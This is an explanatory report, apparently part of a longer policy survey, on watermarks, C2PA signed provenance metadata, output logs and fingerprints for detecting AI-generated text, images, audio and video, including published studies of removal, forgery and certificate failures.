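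### Editing, removal and forgery

Editing weakens a text watermark, even if the editor doesn't intend it to. In OpenAI's test on 400-token passages, the detector found the watermark in 92 percent of the unedited passages. It found the watermark in 66 percent after testers replaced 10 percent of the words with synonyms, and in only 17 percent after they replaced 25 percent. Detection falls this steeply because each token's score also depends on the words just before it, so changing one word disrupts several scores.

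Changing a quarter of the words by hand is a lot of work, but a careful editor who dislikes a chatbot's style might do it without meaning to remove the watermark. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and adds that one can then question whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is fair if a person did the rewriting but much weaker if software did.

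Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that someone without the key can't see which words carry the watermark. They have to change many words to be confident of removing it, which may make the text worse. Some researchers are trying to make removal harder by marking the underlying meaning instead of the individual words. Aaronson says this seems to work but has no theoretical guarantees.

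Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that strong watermarks, meaning those that nobody can remove without clearly damaging the text, are impossible under two assumptions. The assumptions are that a person can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the request, and can make changes that often leave it just as good. Such a person can remove any watermark without knowing the key. Aaronson calls the assumptions plausible, and they become more so as capable open-weight models spread.

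The usual defense of watermarks is that they can be worth having even if a determined person can remove them. Aaronson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both expect watermarks to do more good than harm despite this weakness. Most people who use a chatbot have no reason to hide it, and many who have a reason, such as students in a hurry, won't bother to remove the watermark. One of Aaronson's readers objected that watermarks "don't stop any real criminals".

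Explosives specialists and police had much the same argument about taggants in 1980. The police view was that most offenders don't bother to remove taggants, which was reasonable because a bomber would have had to pick tiny chips out of dangerous material. That view is weaker for AI text, because rewriting text is safe and takes little effort. It also depends on how often people rewrite AI text before they use it, and OpenAI's tests measure only what happens when they do. The view is strongest for bulk uses in which nobody edits the output, such as keeping AI text out of the data used to train new models.

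Researchers have also forged text watermarks. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) finds that no single technique resists both forgery and removal. One published defence is a watermark with a public and a private key, which can expose tampering with the public part. Another is signed metadata, which is very hard to forge but easy to strip from a file.

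## Watermarks in images, audio and video

OpenAI's text watermark was usually undetectable once testers had replaced a quarter of the words. Watermarks in pictures can survive much more alteration, because a picture has far more places to hide a signal. Google's SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising.

### Why media files hold a stronger signal

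A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. Each number usually runs from 0 to 255, and nobody notices if it changes by 1. In a simple spread-spectrum watermark, a secret key determines whether each number is raised or lowered slightly. A detector with the same key checks whether the numbers tend to be shifted in the directions set by the key.

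Each nudge is tiny compared with the natural variation in a picture, but the evidence adds up. Suppose the n numbers typically vary by σ around their average, and the watermark moves each one by d. The marked picture then scores

z = (d/σ) × √n

standard deviations above an unmarked one. With d = 1 and σ = 50, z is about 17.7. The 400-token text with a green-list watermark reached only 6.0. A sound recording contains tens of thousands of numbers per second, and a video contains many pictures, so they have plenty of room too.

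This simple method works only if the detector can line the numbers up with the key. Cropping or rotating a picture shifts them, which can hide the watermark even though the picture looks much the same. Newer systems use neural networks trained to handle such changes.

Logos in flat colours, pixel art and nearly uniform images have little room for a watermark, like a sentence with only one possible last word. A watermark in them tends to be either visible or fragile, so a provider may prefer to leave them unmarked.

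### Marking after generation and during it

Google adds its image watermark to the finished picture (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). A neural network called the encoder makes a copy of the picture with tiny changes, and another network, the decoder, judges whether a picture carries the mark. Google trains the two together by having the encoder mark some pictures, distorting them as users might, and having the decoder tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The encoder also has to keep each copy close to the original. These goals conflict, because a more visible watermark would be easier to detect and could hold more information.

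Other systems add the watermark while the model is making the picture. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a pattern of rings in the random static that many image models start from. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate what the static looked like, then checks it for the pattern. Stable Signature instead adjusts the model's parameters so that every picture carries the same hidden signature.

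Google preferred to watermark finished pictures, mainly for practical reasons. One encoder can serve all of its models, including future ones, whereas a watermark built into a model may need its own detector. Detecting a built-in watermark can also require running generation backwards, which is slow, and Google expects people and platforms to check for watermarks far more often than it adds them.

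The encoder's disadvantage is that it always alters the picture slightly. A watermark added during generation can leave the quality of each picture intact but may make a model's pictures less varied, much as a text watermark can favour "warm" over "cold". *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes this problem in a scheme called Gaussian Shading. The scheme uses one key to confine the static to a single region of the possible patterns, so the pictures have too much in common. A newer scheme, the PRC watermark, avoids the problem by picking a new region for each picture.

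In open-weight models, a watermark in the parameters is harder to leave out than a separate encoder, which people who run the model themselves can omit. The parameters they download already contain the watermark, although they may be able to remove it by altering them. *P2Mark* (2025) applies this approach to speech models. In its tests, the watermark survived noise, filtering and compression about as well as two leading systems that mark finished audio, but all three did poorly against some of the distortions.

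### From a yes-or-no flag to an identifier

As well as giving a yes-or-no answer, a watermark can carry a hidden message, called a payload. Each bit in the payload doubles the number of possible messages. Fritz notes that current text watermarks can hold only a few bits. Meta's audio watermark, AudioSeal, holds 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion messages. SynthID-O, the version of its image watermark that Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

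Even a 136-bit payload holds only 17 characters of plain text, so a payload is most useful as a reference number for a record stored elsewhere. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* that someone has to run the database of these records. They think it would need to be centralised, because otherwise people would have to query every provider.

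Film studios have long watermarked individual copies so that they can trace a leak to the person who received the copy, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025). Watermarks in cinemas can also help identify the seat from which someone filmed the screen. These marks are much like the serial number on a gun. Google uses its watermark's payload to distinguish between models and customers, and a provider could encode a user's account number in the same way.

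The payload is more fragile than the mark. When Google applied the harshest edits in its tests, SynthID-O recovered 98 percent of the individual bits. But if errors were spread evenly, all 136 bits would be correct in only about 7 percent of pictures. The real share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures. Designers can also use some of the bits to correct errors, though that leaves fewer for the message. Google's system detects the mark separately from the payload, so it can still identify a picture as AI-generated when it can't read the message.

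### SynthID in 2026

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 for a limited group of customers. It had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025 and, a year later, more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio.

OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark for its images in May 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reported. PPC Land also lists the voice company ElevenLabs, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the chipmaker Nvidia as users. When companies share a watermark, platforms can run fewer detectors, but a method that removes it could then work on several companies' output.

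For audio, SynthID puts the mark in the sound wave. For video, it marks each frame and treats the soundtrack separately. Google's Gemini app can therefore report, for example, that the sound carries a watermark between the tenth and twentieth seconds while the frames carry none. This is useful if someone has added an AI voice to real footage. OpenAI's detector handles still images and audio but not video, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union.

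YouTube has come close to creating a checkpoint for AI content. If it finds a SynthID watermark or signed metadata in a video, it adds an AI label that the uploader can't change. Elsewhere, someone usually has to be suspicious enough to upload the file to a detector. Google said in May 2026 that people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times, a small number compared with 100 billion marked items.

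### Compression, cropping and other everyday edits

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of everyday edit, including compression, cropping, rotation, colour filters and added text. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest edits. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each of six detectors found.

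| Watermark | Payload in bits | No edits | Edits of random strength | Harshest edits | Harshest combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 136 | 100% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 32 | 100% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 256 | 99.98% | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 100 | 100% | 79% | 69% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 100% | 72% | 67% | 27% |
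| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 100 | 100% | 70% | 60% | 7% |

All of the watermarks worked almost perfectly on untouched pictures, so a test without edits is a poor measure of how useful a watermark will be. A screenshot often involves resizing, cropping and fresh compression, so the last column better reflects what a picture may go through online. Detection also varied widely with the type of edit. StegaStamp survived even the harshest compression and noise, but its detection rate fell to about 15 percent under the harshest cropping, rotation and similar edits.

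The watermarks also differed in how much they harmed the pictures. Google collected 10,000 human ratings for each system and compared how often people saw flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. StegaStamp added visible flaws most often and SynthID-O least often. Standard automated measures of picture quality missed some obvious defects, so a regulator who relied on those measures could approve a watermark that users would dislike.

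These results are impressive, but Google was testing its own product. It chose the edits and their strengths, and had trained SynthID to withstand such edits. The main test used pictures at the size SynthID-O was designed for, while most of its rivals were designed for smaller ones. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because Google offers SynthID-O only to partners.

Checking everything people post would still produce too many false positives. Fernandez cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images a day in 2020, so a detector at Google's test setting could have made millions of errors a day. Google's method lets the detector give no answer when the evidence is unclear, which reduces errors but leaves some watermarked images unidentified.

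Audio watermarks also work almost perfectly on untouched files, but most audio is compressed before it reaches listeners. In a 2023 test cited by Serra and colleagues, an older system called Audiowmark misread about 3 percent of payload bits before common changes to the sound and 14 percent after. Microsoft's WavMark, which uses a neural network, misread only about 0.5 percent under similar conditions. A 2024 study found that AudioSeal was better still at detecting whether a mark was present.

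Re-recording has proved much harder for audio watermarks to survive. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems, including AudioSeal, WavMark and Audiowmark. None of their designers had claimed that the watermark would survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Serra and colleagues conclude from the study that all currently available audio watermarks are vulnerable to re-recording. Echoes, background noise and the limits of the equipment can destroy the watermark while leaving the words clear. People often re-record sound innocently, for example by filming a television with a phone.

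There is less evidence for video. Fritz found that researchers had developed most video watermarks to protect copyright and had not tested whether they suit AI-generated content. They usually tested the watermarks on short clips, although real videos can be long and be compressed several times. VideoSeal is one of the few systems designed for AI video, and its developers report that it weakens under extreme warping.

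### Deliberate removal

A watermark that survives everyday edits may still fail against someone who is trying to remove it, because an attacker can try one change after another and keep whichever works best.

The audio study by Wen and colleagues is the broadest independent test of watermark removal. They attacked more than 200,000 marked recordings of speech and music, using 22 methods in 109 configurations. The simulated attackers knew nothing about how the watermarks worked and had no access to the detectors. Eight of the methods were highly effective against all nine watermarks tested. The researchers also measured sound quality, because removal is of little use to an attacker if it ruins the recording.

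Generative AI makes watermarks easier to remove. Serra and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which resynthesising the sound with neural networks removed both older and newer kinds of watermark. Fritz doubts that any image or video watermark can fully resist similar treatment, and the impossibility proof by Barak and colleagues supports that doubt.

The detection rates that Google published for SynthID-O cover only everyday edits, so they don't show how well it resists a skilled attacker. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They rely partly on keeping the encoder and decoder secret, because an attacker who can study either one has a much easier task. The secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to check Google's claims.

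In March 2026 an independent project reported that it had greatly weakened the SynthID watermark in Gemini images without visibly damaging them. PPC Land cites a measurement of the signal's strength, which does not show how often Google's detector would miss the altered images. Nobody had independently replicated the work, and Google had not published a response. The result is a reason for outside tests of SynthID, but it does not prove that the watermark is broken.

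If someone breaks a watermark, the provider can improve its detector immediately, but a stronger encoder would protect only new content because the provider can't change files already in circulation. The detector must also keep recognising old versions of the watermark, which may let attackers keep exploiting the weaknesses in those versions.

### When a real photograph reads as AI-generated

Forgers can discredit a real image or recording by adding a watermark that falsely marks it as AI-generated. A politician caught on camera could then claim that the video is fake and point to a detector that labels it as AI-generated. In a 2026 report, Microsoft uses the term "reversal" attacks for attempts to make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real.

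Fritz describes experiments in which researchers forged image watermarks. They used examples of marked and unmarked pictures to alter images so that detectors wrongly reported them as watermarked, and the forgeries often fooled other detectors too. PPC Land says that the regularities behind the March 2026 project could also let someone put a SynthID watermark on content that AI did not make, though this claim also lacks independent confirmation. Serra and colleagues found that most research on audio watermarks considers only removal, so much less is known about how easily people can forge them.

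A real photograph can also acquire a genuine watermark if the photographer uses an AI tool for a small edit, such as removing a speck of dust. Google's detector can highlight the parts of a picture most likely to carry the watermark, which may help an editor see what to examine.

A forged watermark could lead a newsroom to reject a true picture or falsely accuse someone of faking it, and could cast doubt on genuine evidence in court. The low false positive rates in tests offer little reassurance, because forgery is deliberate. Before relying on a watermark reading, a newsroom or court would want the original file, testimony from the person who made it, or other recordings of the same event.

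Providers can make forgery harder. Google trains its encoder to fit each watermark to the picture, so copying the mark onto another picture is less likely to work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of something the provider's model produced. The Decoder reports that Microsoft wants public verification tools to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic specialists. That would prevent some false accusations, but people would more often get no answer.

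### Which schemes are mature

The European Commission published the studies by Fritz and by Serra and colleagues in May 2026 to inform its code of practice on marking AI content. Neither recommends a particular watermark. Fritz found "no clear winner" for images and video and expects watermark designers and attackers to keep countering each other. He thinks machine-learning systems are the most promising because designers can retrain them to withstand new attacks.

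Serra and colleagues consider the older audio techniques mature, in that companies already sell products based on them. But those products were mostly built to protect copyright, which only requires an owner to find its own mark. Vendors often keep the details secret, and there is no common test for comparing the products. The newer neural systems are generally more robust but need more computing power and have no established standard. They conclude that audio watermarks can withstand accidental damage and low-effort attempts at removal, which is much easier than resisting a determined attacker.

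Fritz finished his manuscript in October 2025, and some of it is already out of date. He complained that Google had published too little about SynthID for anyone to judge it, but Google released its detailed paper that same month. He also described most watermarks as research projects with little real-world use. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID, and the total number of items marked with it is now roughly ten times what it was in May 2025. On the published evidence, still-image watermarks are ready for routine labelling, audio watermarks are ready where re-recording is unlikely, and video watermarks need more testing. None of them is secure enough to be the only evidence that a recording is real or fake.

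## Signed provenance metadata

A signed record attached to a file can hold far more information than a watermark, including which model made a picture, when it was made and what people changed afterwards. But the record can be removed, and social networks often strip it from uploaded files.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the C2PA standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition drew on two earlier projects, one run by Adobe and the other by the BBC and Microsoft. Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photographs in October 2023. In *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), the coalition reported that it had more than 500 members by July 2026.

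### What a Content Credential contains

Suppose someone asks an online image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The provider's software adds a Content Credential to the file before sending it. C2PA (2025) divides this record into assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are statements about the file. One must record how the file began, for example that an AI model generated it or that someone opened an existing file for editing. Optional assertions can name the model, include the prompt, describe how much human oversight there was and mark the parts of a picture that AI altered.

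Another compulsory assertion, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the picture. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a larger amount of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly make a second picture with the same hash.

The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The provider signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the provider holds. If H is the hash function, the steps are:

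binding = H(picture)

claim = H(binding), H(second assertion), H(third assertion), …

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can sign with that key. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the binding. If they also alter the binding, its hash no longer matches the claim, and if they alter the claim, the signature fails. They could delete the whole record and sign a new one with their own key, but the new signature would be under a different name.

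In a certificate, an organisation called a certification authority confirms who owns the public key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. The coalition publishes a trust list of authorities, which issue certificates for cameras and software that have passed its conformance programme.

When someone edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new signed record and keeps the old one, so the file contains a history of the picture. An edit made in other software is missing from that history.

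### What a checker can confirm

A checker recomputes the hashes, tests the signature and traces the certificate back to the trust list. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), defines three grades for the record. A "well-formed" record follows the rules of the format. A "valid" record also has an intact signature made while the certificate was in force, and the checker has found no sign that the authority withdrew the certificate. A "trusted" record also traces back to an authority on the checker's list.

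The coalition itself says that none of these grades concerns whether the statements are true, and Fritz points out that the standard does not require anyone to verify them before signing. A camera will put a valid signature on a photograph of a staged accident. The checker learns who made the statements, so a record's reliability depends largely on the signer's honesty and security.

A provenance record is usually better evidence that AI was involved than that it was not. An AI provider has little to gain by falsely labelling its own output as AI-generated, whereas someone passing off a fake as news has a lot to gain from a record attributing it to a camera. An honest record can still mislead. Anthropic notes that its credential shows only that Claude processed a file, and people sometimes use Claude just to convert one.

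### Hard to alter, easy to lose

A hard binding fails as soon as anyone changes a single byte that the hash covers, whereas editing weakens a watermark gradually. Ordinary use therefore easily breaks a signed record, though the record is good at revealing alterations.

The coalition acknowledges in its security notes that C2PA does not prevent someone from removing the record completely. Removing it takes no skill and can happen by accident. A screenshot is a new file that never had a record, and converting or re-saving a picture can drop the record too. Fritz adds that records often exceed 10 kilobytes and are sometimes larger than the picture itself, so many image hosts strip them to save space. C2PA has covered plain-text files since version 2.3, but copying the words out of such a file can still lose the record.

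Removing a Content Credential may leave no trace, unlike removing a gun's serial number. A missing credential, like a missing watermark, is therefore not evidence of tampering.

Signed records are much harder to forge than watermarks. Researchers have forged image watermarks by studying marked pictures, but studying signed files does not reveal the private key needed to sign new ones. Providers can also let everyone check signed records. Anthropic offers a free public checker for its Content Credentials, but limits its watermark detector to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers. One likely reason is that access to a watermark detector can help people remove the mark, while the public key used to check a signature does not help anyone forge one.

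### What platforms do with the records

Most people come across AI pictures on social networks. A record helps them only if the network reads it and shows a label, or leaves it in the file for others to check. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

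Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had become more consistent about attaching records to its output.

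IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, attributes many of the remaining failures to incompatible formats. Meta's AI tool used an unsigned label in ordinary photo metadata, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Instagram seemed to look only for that label, and LinkedIn only for C2PA records. Pinterest looked for both but could not interpret Google's records, which were more complex than OpenAI's. LinkedIn therefore missed Meta's content and Pinterest missed Google's, which would explain why both labelled about two-thirds of the total. IPTC recommends that AI tools attach both kinds of label.

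These audits counted labels, so they don't show how many records survived. A platform can read a record, label the post and then delete the record, or keep the record and show no label. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

The *Washington Post* ran a smaller test in 2025, uploading one AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that AI had made it, and most platforms stripped or ignored important metadata, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. One video is weak evidence about any single platform, but this fits the statement in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that most ways of uploading a file remove the provenance record.

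The *Post*'s article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, calls the standard "effectively useless" if social media platforms do not implement it. That is nearly true for the general public, though a newsroom that gets the original file from a photographer can still check it. Unlike the federal agencies that had to install detectors under the 1988 gun law, the platforms in these audits had only promised to look for AI marks. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" but lack the will. IPTC explains that AI providers that sign the EU's code of practice, which calls for signed metadata, also agree to keep existing marks when their AI systems transform a file.

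### When a certificate goes bad

In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that allowed the camera to sign pictures it had not taken, and he later obtained a signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and announced in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). It told customers that the credentials on their existing photographs, including genuine ones, no longer counted as proof.

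Withdrawing a certificate, known as revocation, works only if verification tools check for it. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack made one tool check for revocation, it rejected his forged pictures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA published seven months after Nikon's announcement, dates the revocation to November 2025. Adobe's tool still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

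The specification recommends that signing software attach a fresh statement from the certification authority that the certificate is good. Checkers must use this statement if they find one. If there is none, they can ask the authority online but do not have to, because the query could reveal to an observer which file someone is examining.

Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a serious mistake because a forger with a compromised key can go undetected. They prefer that checkers download lists of all revoked certificates, which they say protects privacy better than asking about one certificate at a time. The specification rules out such lists because they are large and slow to download. That objection is reasonable for a phone checking one picture, but weak for a social network, which could download a list once and use it for millions of files.

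Certificates also expire, and a signed record then fails verification unless it has a time stamp. The signer can get one from an independent service, which confirms that the signature existed while the certificate was in force. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

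A time stamp can also keep a signature valid if the authority later revokes the certificate, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. This makes sense if a thief steals a key on a known date, because earlier signatures are still good, but less sense for a flaw like Nikon's, which cast doubt on the camera's signatures from the first day.

In the security analysis, the researchers also changed the date that checkers displayed for one picture and the location recorded in another, and the checkers gave no warning. The location was unprotected because the standard allows some parts of a file to be left out of the hash, so that people can remove private details later. The World Privacy Forum warns that products could still override the standard's privacy protections. Approved checkers also gave conflicting results for the same file. The coalition says its conformance programme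 assures that products check records correctly, but the researchers say approval depends largely on self-reporting by manufacturers.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures yet. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Their examples justify the caution. The underlying cryptography held up, but the signatures left things out and the checkers skipped steps. Some of these problems are easier to fix than a broken watermark, because a checker updated to look for revoked certificates will also catch forgeries already in circulation.

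### Finding a lost record through a watermark

The standard includes a way to recover a record after the metadata is lost. The signer hides in the picture a watermark containing a reference number, and stores a copy of the record in an online repository. If the picture loses its metadata, a checker can read the number from the watermark and use it to fetch the record. The coalition calls a record linked this way a Durable Content Credential.

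Combining a signed record with a watermark keeps the record's detail and much of the watermark's durability. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a disagreement between the two also gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. A picture might, for example, have both a camera's signature and an AI company's watermark.

But the recovered record describes the original file, and its hash will not match a screenshot or compressed copy. The checker can confirm that the record is genuine but cannot use the hash to confirm that the copy is faithful, so a person has to compare the copy with the record. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a signed photograph whose record includes a thumbnail, which would reveal a large change but perhaps not a small one.

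The main drawback is that somebody has to run the repository for as long as people might want to check the file. The coalition does not run a central one, and each operator can set its own privacy policy. Some services need the whole image to search for a record, while others need only the number from the watermark, which reveals less about what the user is checking.

The link is also only as secure as the watermark. If someone removes the watermark, the checker cannot use it to find the record. Forgery could do more harm. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that a specially made picture could be matched to somebody else's genuine record and so acquire another file's history.

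If a picture has neither metadata nor a watermark, the checker can compute a content fingerprint and search the repository for a similar one. The search can return near matches as well as exact ones, so the coalition recommends that a person review any record it returns.

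## Logs, content fingerprints and model fingerprints

When a text or picture has no readable mark, a checker can still compare it with records of what AI systems have produced. This method adds nothing to the content, so there is no mark to remove.

People use "fingerprinting" for several techniques. A provider can log its outputs in full and search the log for a match, or keep only a content fingerprint of each output. A model fingerprint is a trait of the model itself.

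### Searching a log of past outputs

To make a log searchable, the provider's software turns each stored text into a list of numbers that represents its words or its meaning. It does the same with the text someone wants to check, then looks for the closest stored entry. If q is the list for the text in question and y₁ to y_N are the lists for the stored outputs, then

score = the largest value of (q · yᵢ) / (|q| × |yᵢ|)

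An exact copy scores 1, and a reworded copy scores less. The provider reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more reworded text but also flags more people who happened to write something similar.

The main published test of searching stored answers is *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), by Krishna, Song and colleagues. They stored 3,000 answers from each of three language models, used software to reword the answers heavily, and searched the stored answers for a match to each reworded version. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best search method, which compared texts by the words they shared, identified 96 to 98 percent of the reworded answers. A neural network that compared their meaning identified 85 to 88 percent. A green-list watermark, tested on two of the models, was still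 detectable in only 51 to 56 percent.

A real log would be much larger, so the researchers also searched collections of up to 15 million AI-generated passages. When the collection grew from 1 million to 15 million, detection of reworded passages fell from 98 to 97 percent for text in the style of old books, and from 90 to 80 percent for text in the style of Wikipedia. With more stored passages, a human-written text is more likely to resemble one of them by chance. The provider then has to raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1 percent, and so misses more reworded text.

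Krishna and colleagues note that a popular service may answer millions of requests a day, so 15 million outputs might cover only a few days. The test does not show whether a log covering several years would have the matching problem that caused Maryland's collection of cartridge cases to fail. The researchers also think a 1 percent false positive rate is probably too high in practice.

Log searches can work on shorter texts than watermarks can. In a collection of 2 million outputs, a log search found less than a quarter of reworded passages when given only 20 tokens, but came close to its best performance with 50 tokens. Text watermarks generally need about 200 tokens.

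A match in the log shows that the system produced the text, but not that it composed it. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the log will contain nearly the whole essay, and a search will find a close match. A watermark detector would be less likely to flag the essay, because the chatbot chose few of the words. The provider could avoid some false accusations by also checking what the user submitted, but it would then have to store users' requests as well as the outputs.

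A failed log search is also hard to interpret. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that the search may have missed a faithful paraphrase, or repeated rewording may have changed the meaning so much that the text is no longer the same. It still suggests that searching logs could be the most accurate way to detect AI text where the law allows it, and that courts could use it when parties request access to a provider's records.

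### Matching copies of pictures, sound and video

Unlike the hash in a Content Credential, a content fingerprint has to stay almost the same when someone compresses or slightly edits a file. One simple method divides a picture into 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which produces a string of 64 bits. Compression barely changes the overall brightness of a square, so a compressed copy will have nearly the same string. The software might report a match if two strings differ in no more than 10 places.

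This tolerance causes false matches when a provider stores many fingerprints. If the bits of unrelated pictures were like coin flips, two such pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. If a provider stored 100 billion fingerprints, roughly one for each item Google has watermarked, an unrelated photograph would match about 1,000 of them by chance. Real pictures would match by chance more often, because many have a bright sky above dark ground. Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer but require more storage and computing.

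Content fingerprints are already in wide use. Platforms use Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find known images of child abuse, and Google uses Content ID to find copyrighted material. Both search for copies of items that someone has chosen to list, whereas an AI provider would have to list everything its systems make.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), finds that content fingerprints work very well after everyday handling, such as a change of file format or a small loss of quality. They work badly when someone reuses only part of a picture. If a forger pastes an AI-generated face into a real photograph, the result will probably not match the fingerprint of the picture the face came from, because the two pictures are too different overall.

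People can also defeat the matching on purpose. Young and colleagues describe changes that stop a copy from matching without viewers noticing, and others that make an innocent picture match the wrong entry. Like the C2PA coalition, they recommend that a person review possible matches. They conclude that fingerprints cannot provide high-confidence proof of where a picture came from, but could be useful in high-stakes manual investigations.

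### What a provider has to keep

Storage is not the main obstacle to logging text. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that logging everything ChatGPT wrote would take 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. At that rate, twenty years of logs, the period for which American gun dealers once had to keep their records, would take 1,200 terabytes. ChatGPT's output has grown since then, but a large company could store many times that amount. A search took 130 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for an investigator with one suspicious text, but a platform checking every post would need a much faster system.

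Fingerprints of pictures take up even less space. A hundred billion 64-bit fingerprints would fit in 0.8 terabytes. But a person who reviews a match needs to see the original, or at least a thumbnail. Thumbnails of 10 kilobytes each would bring the total to about 1,000 terabytes. Video needs more space because the provider may have to store fingerprints for many frames as well as the soundtrack.

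Deleting the originals protects users' privacy but makes the fingerprinting method harder to replace. If researchers find a serious weakness in the method, the provider can't compute new fingerprints for outputs it has deleted, so those outputs would remain searchable only by the old method.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes logs and content fingerprints optional. It suggests logs for text and fingerprints for sound and pictures, but treats neither as sufficient without marks. Providers that sign the code and choose to keep such records must limit them to outputs, set limited retention periods, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. The code does not give a number of days. Users get some control over what the provider logs and for how long, which is sensible for privacy but makes the log much less useful for tracing, because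 someone who planned to misuse a system would have reason to choose the shortest period.

### Identifying the model behind an output

Different image models leave different statistical traces in their pictures, such as patterns in the fine noise. These traces are unintended, like the scratches a gun leaves on a cartridge case, and researchers likewise use them to identify the source. They collect many pictures from each of several models and train a program called a classifier to tell which model made a picture. According to Fritz, academic studies have shown that such classifiers can often tell whether a picture came from DALL-E, Stable Diffusion or Midjourney.

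A classifier of this kind can choose only among the models it was trained to recognize. It may attribute a picture from a new model to the wrong one with high confidence, and its makers have to retrain it whenever a provider releases an update. Even a correct result identifies only the model, not which of its possibly millions of users made the picture.

A developer can also plant a trait, as Stable Signature does in image models. A planted trait gives a clearer signal than natural traces, but the developer has to add it before releasing the model, and later changes to the parameters may remove it.

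### Proving that one model derives from another

Sometimes an examiner needs to identify a whole model. A company may suspect that a competitor's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model, or a regulator may want to know which open-weight model an unfamiliar service is running. This is easier than identifying the source of a single paragraph because the examiner can query the suspect model as often as necessary. But methods that rely on these queries are of little use for tracing a paragraph found online.

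An examiner who has the parameters of both models can look for natural similarities between them, or between the internal activity they produce in response to the same input. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) sets the requirement that such a test should still match a modified copy to its source without matching unrelated models. Comparing parameters identifies modified copies less reliably after extensive further training, or after someone has removed whole parts of the model. The developer doesn't have to prepare anything for these tests, so an examiner can use them on models already in circulation.

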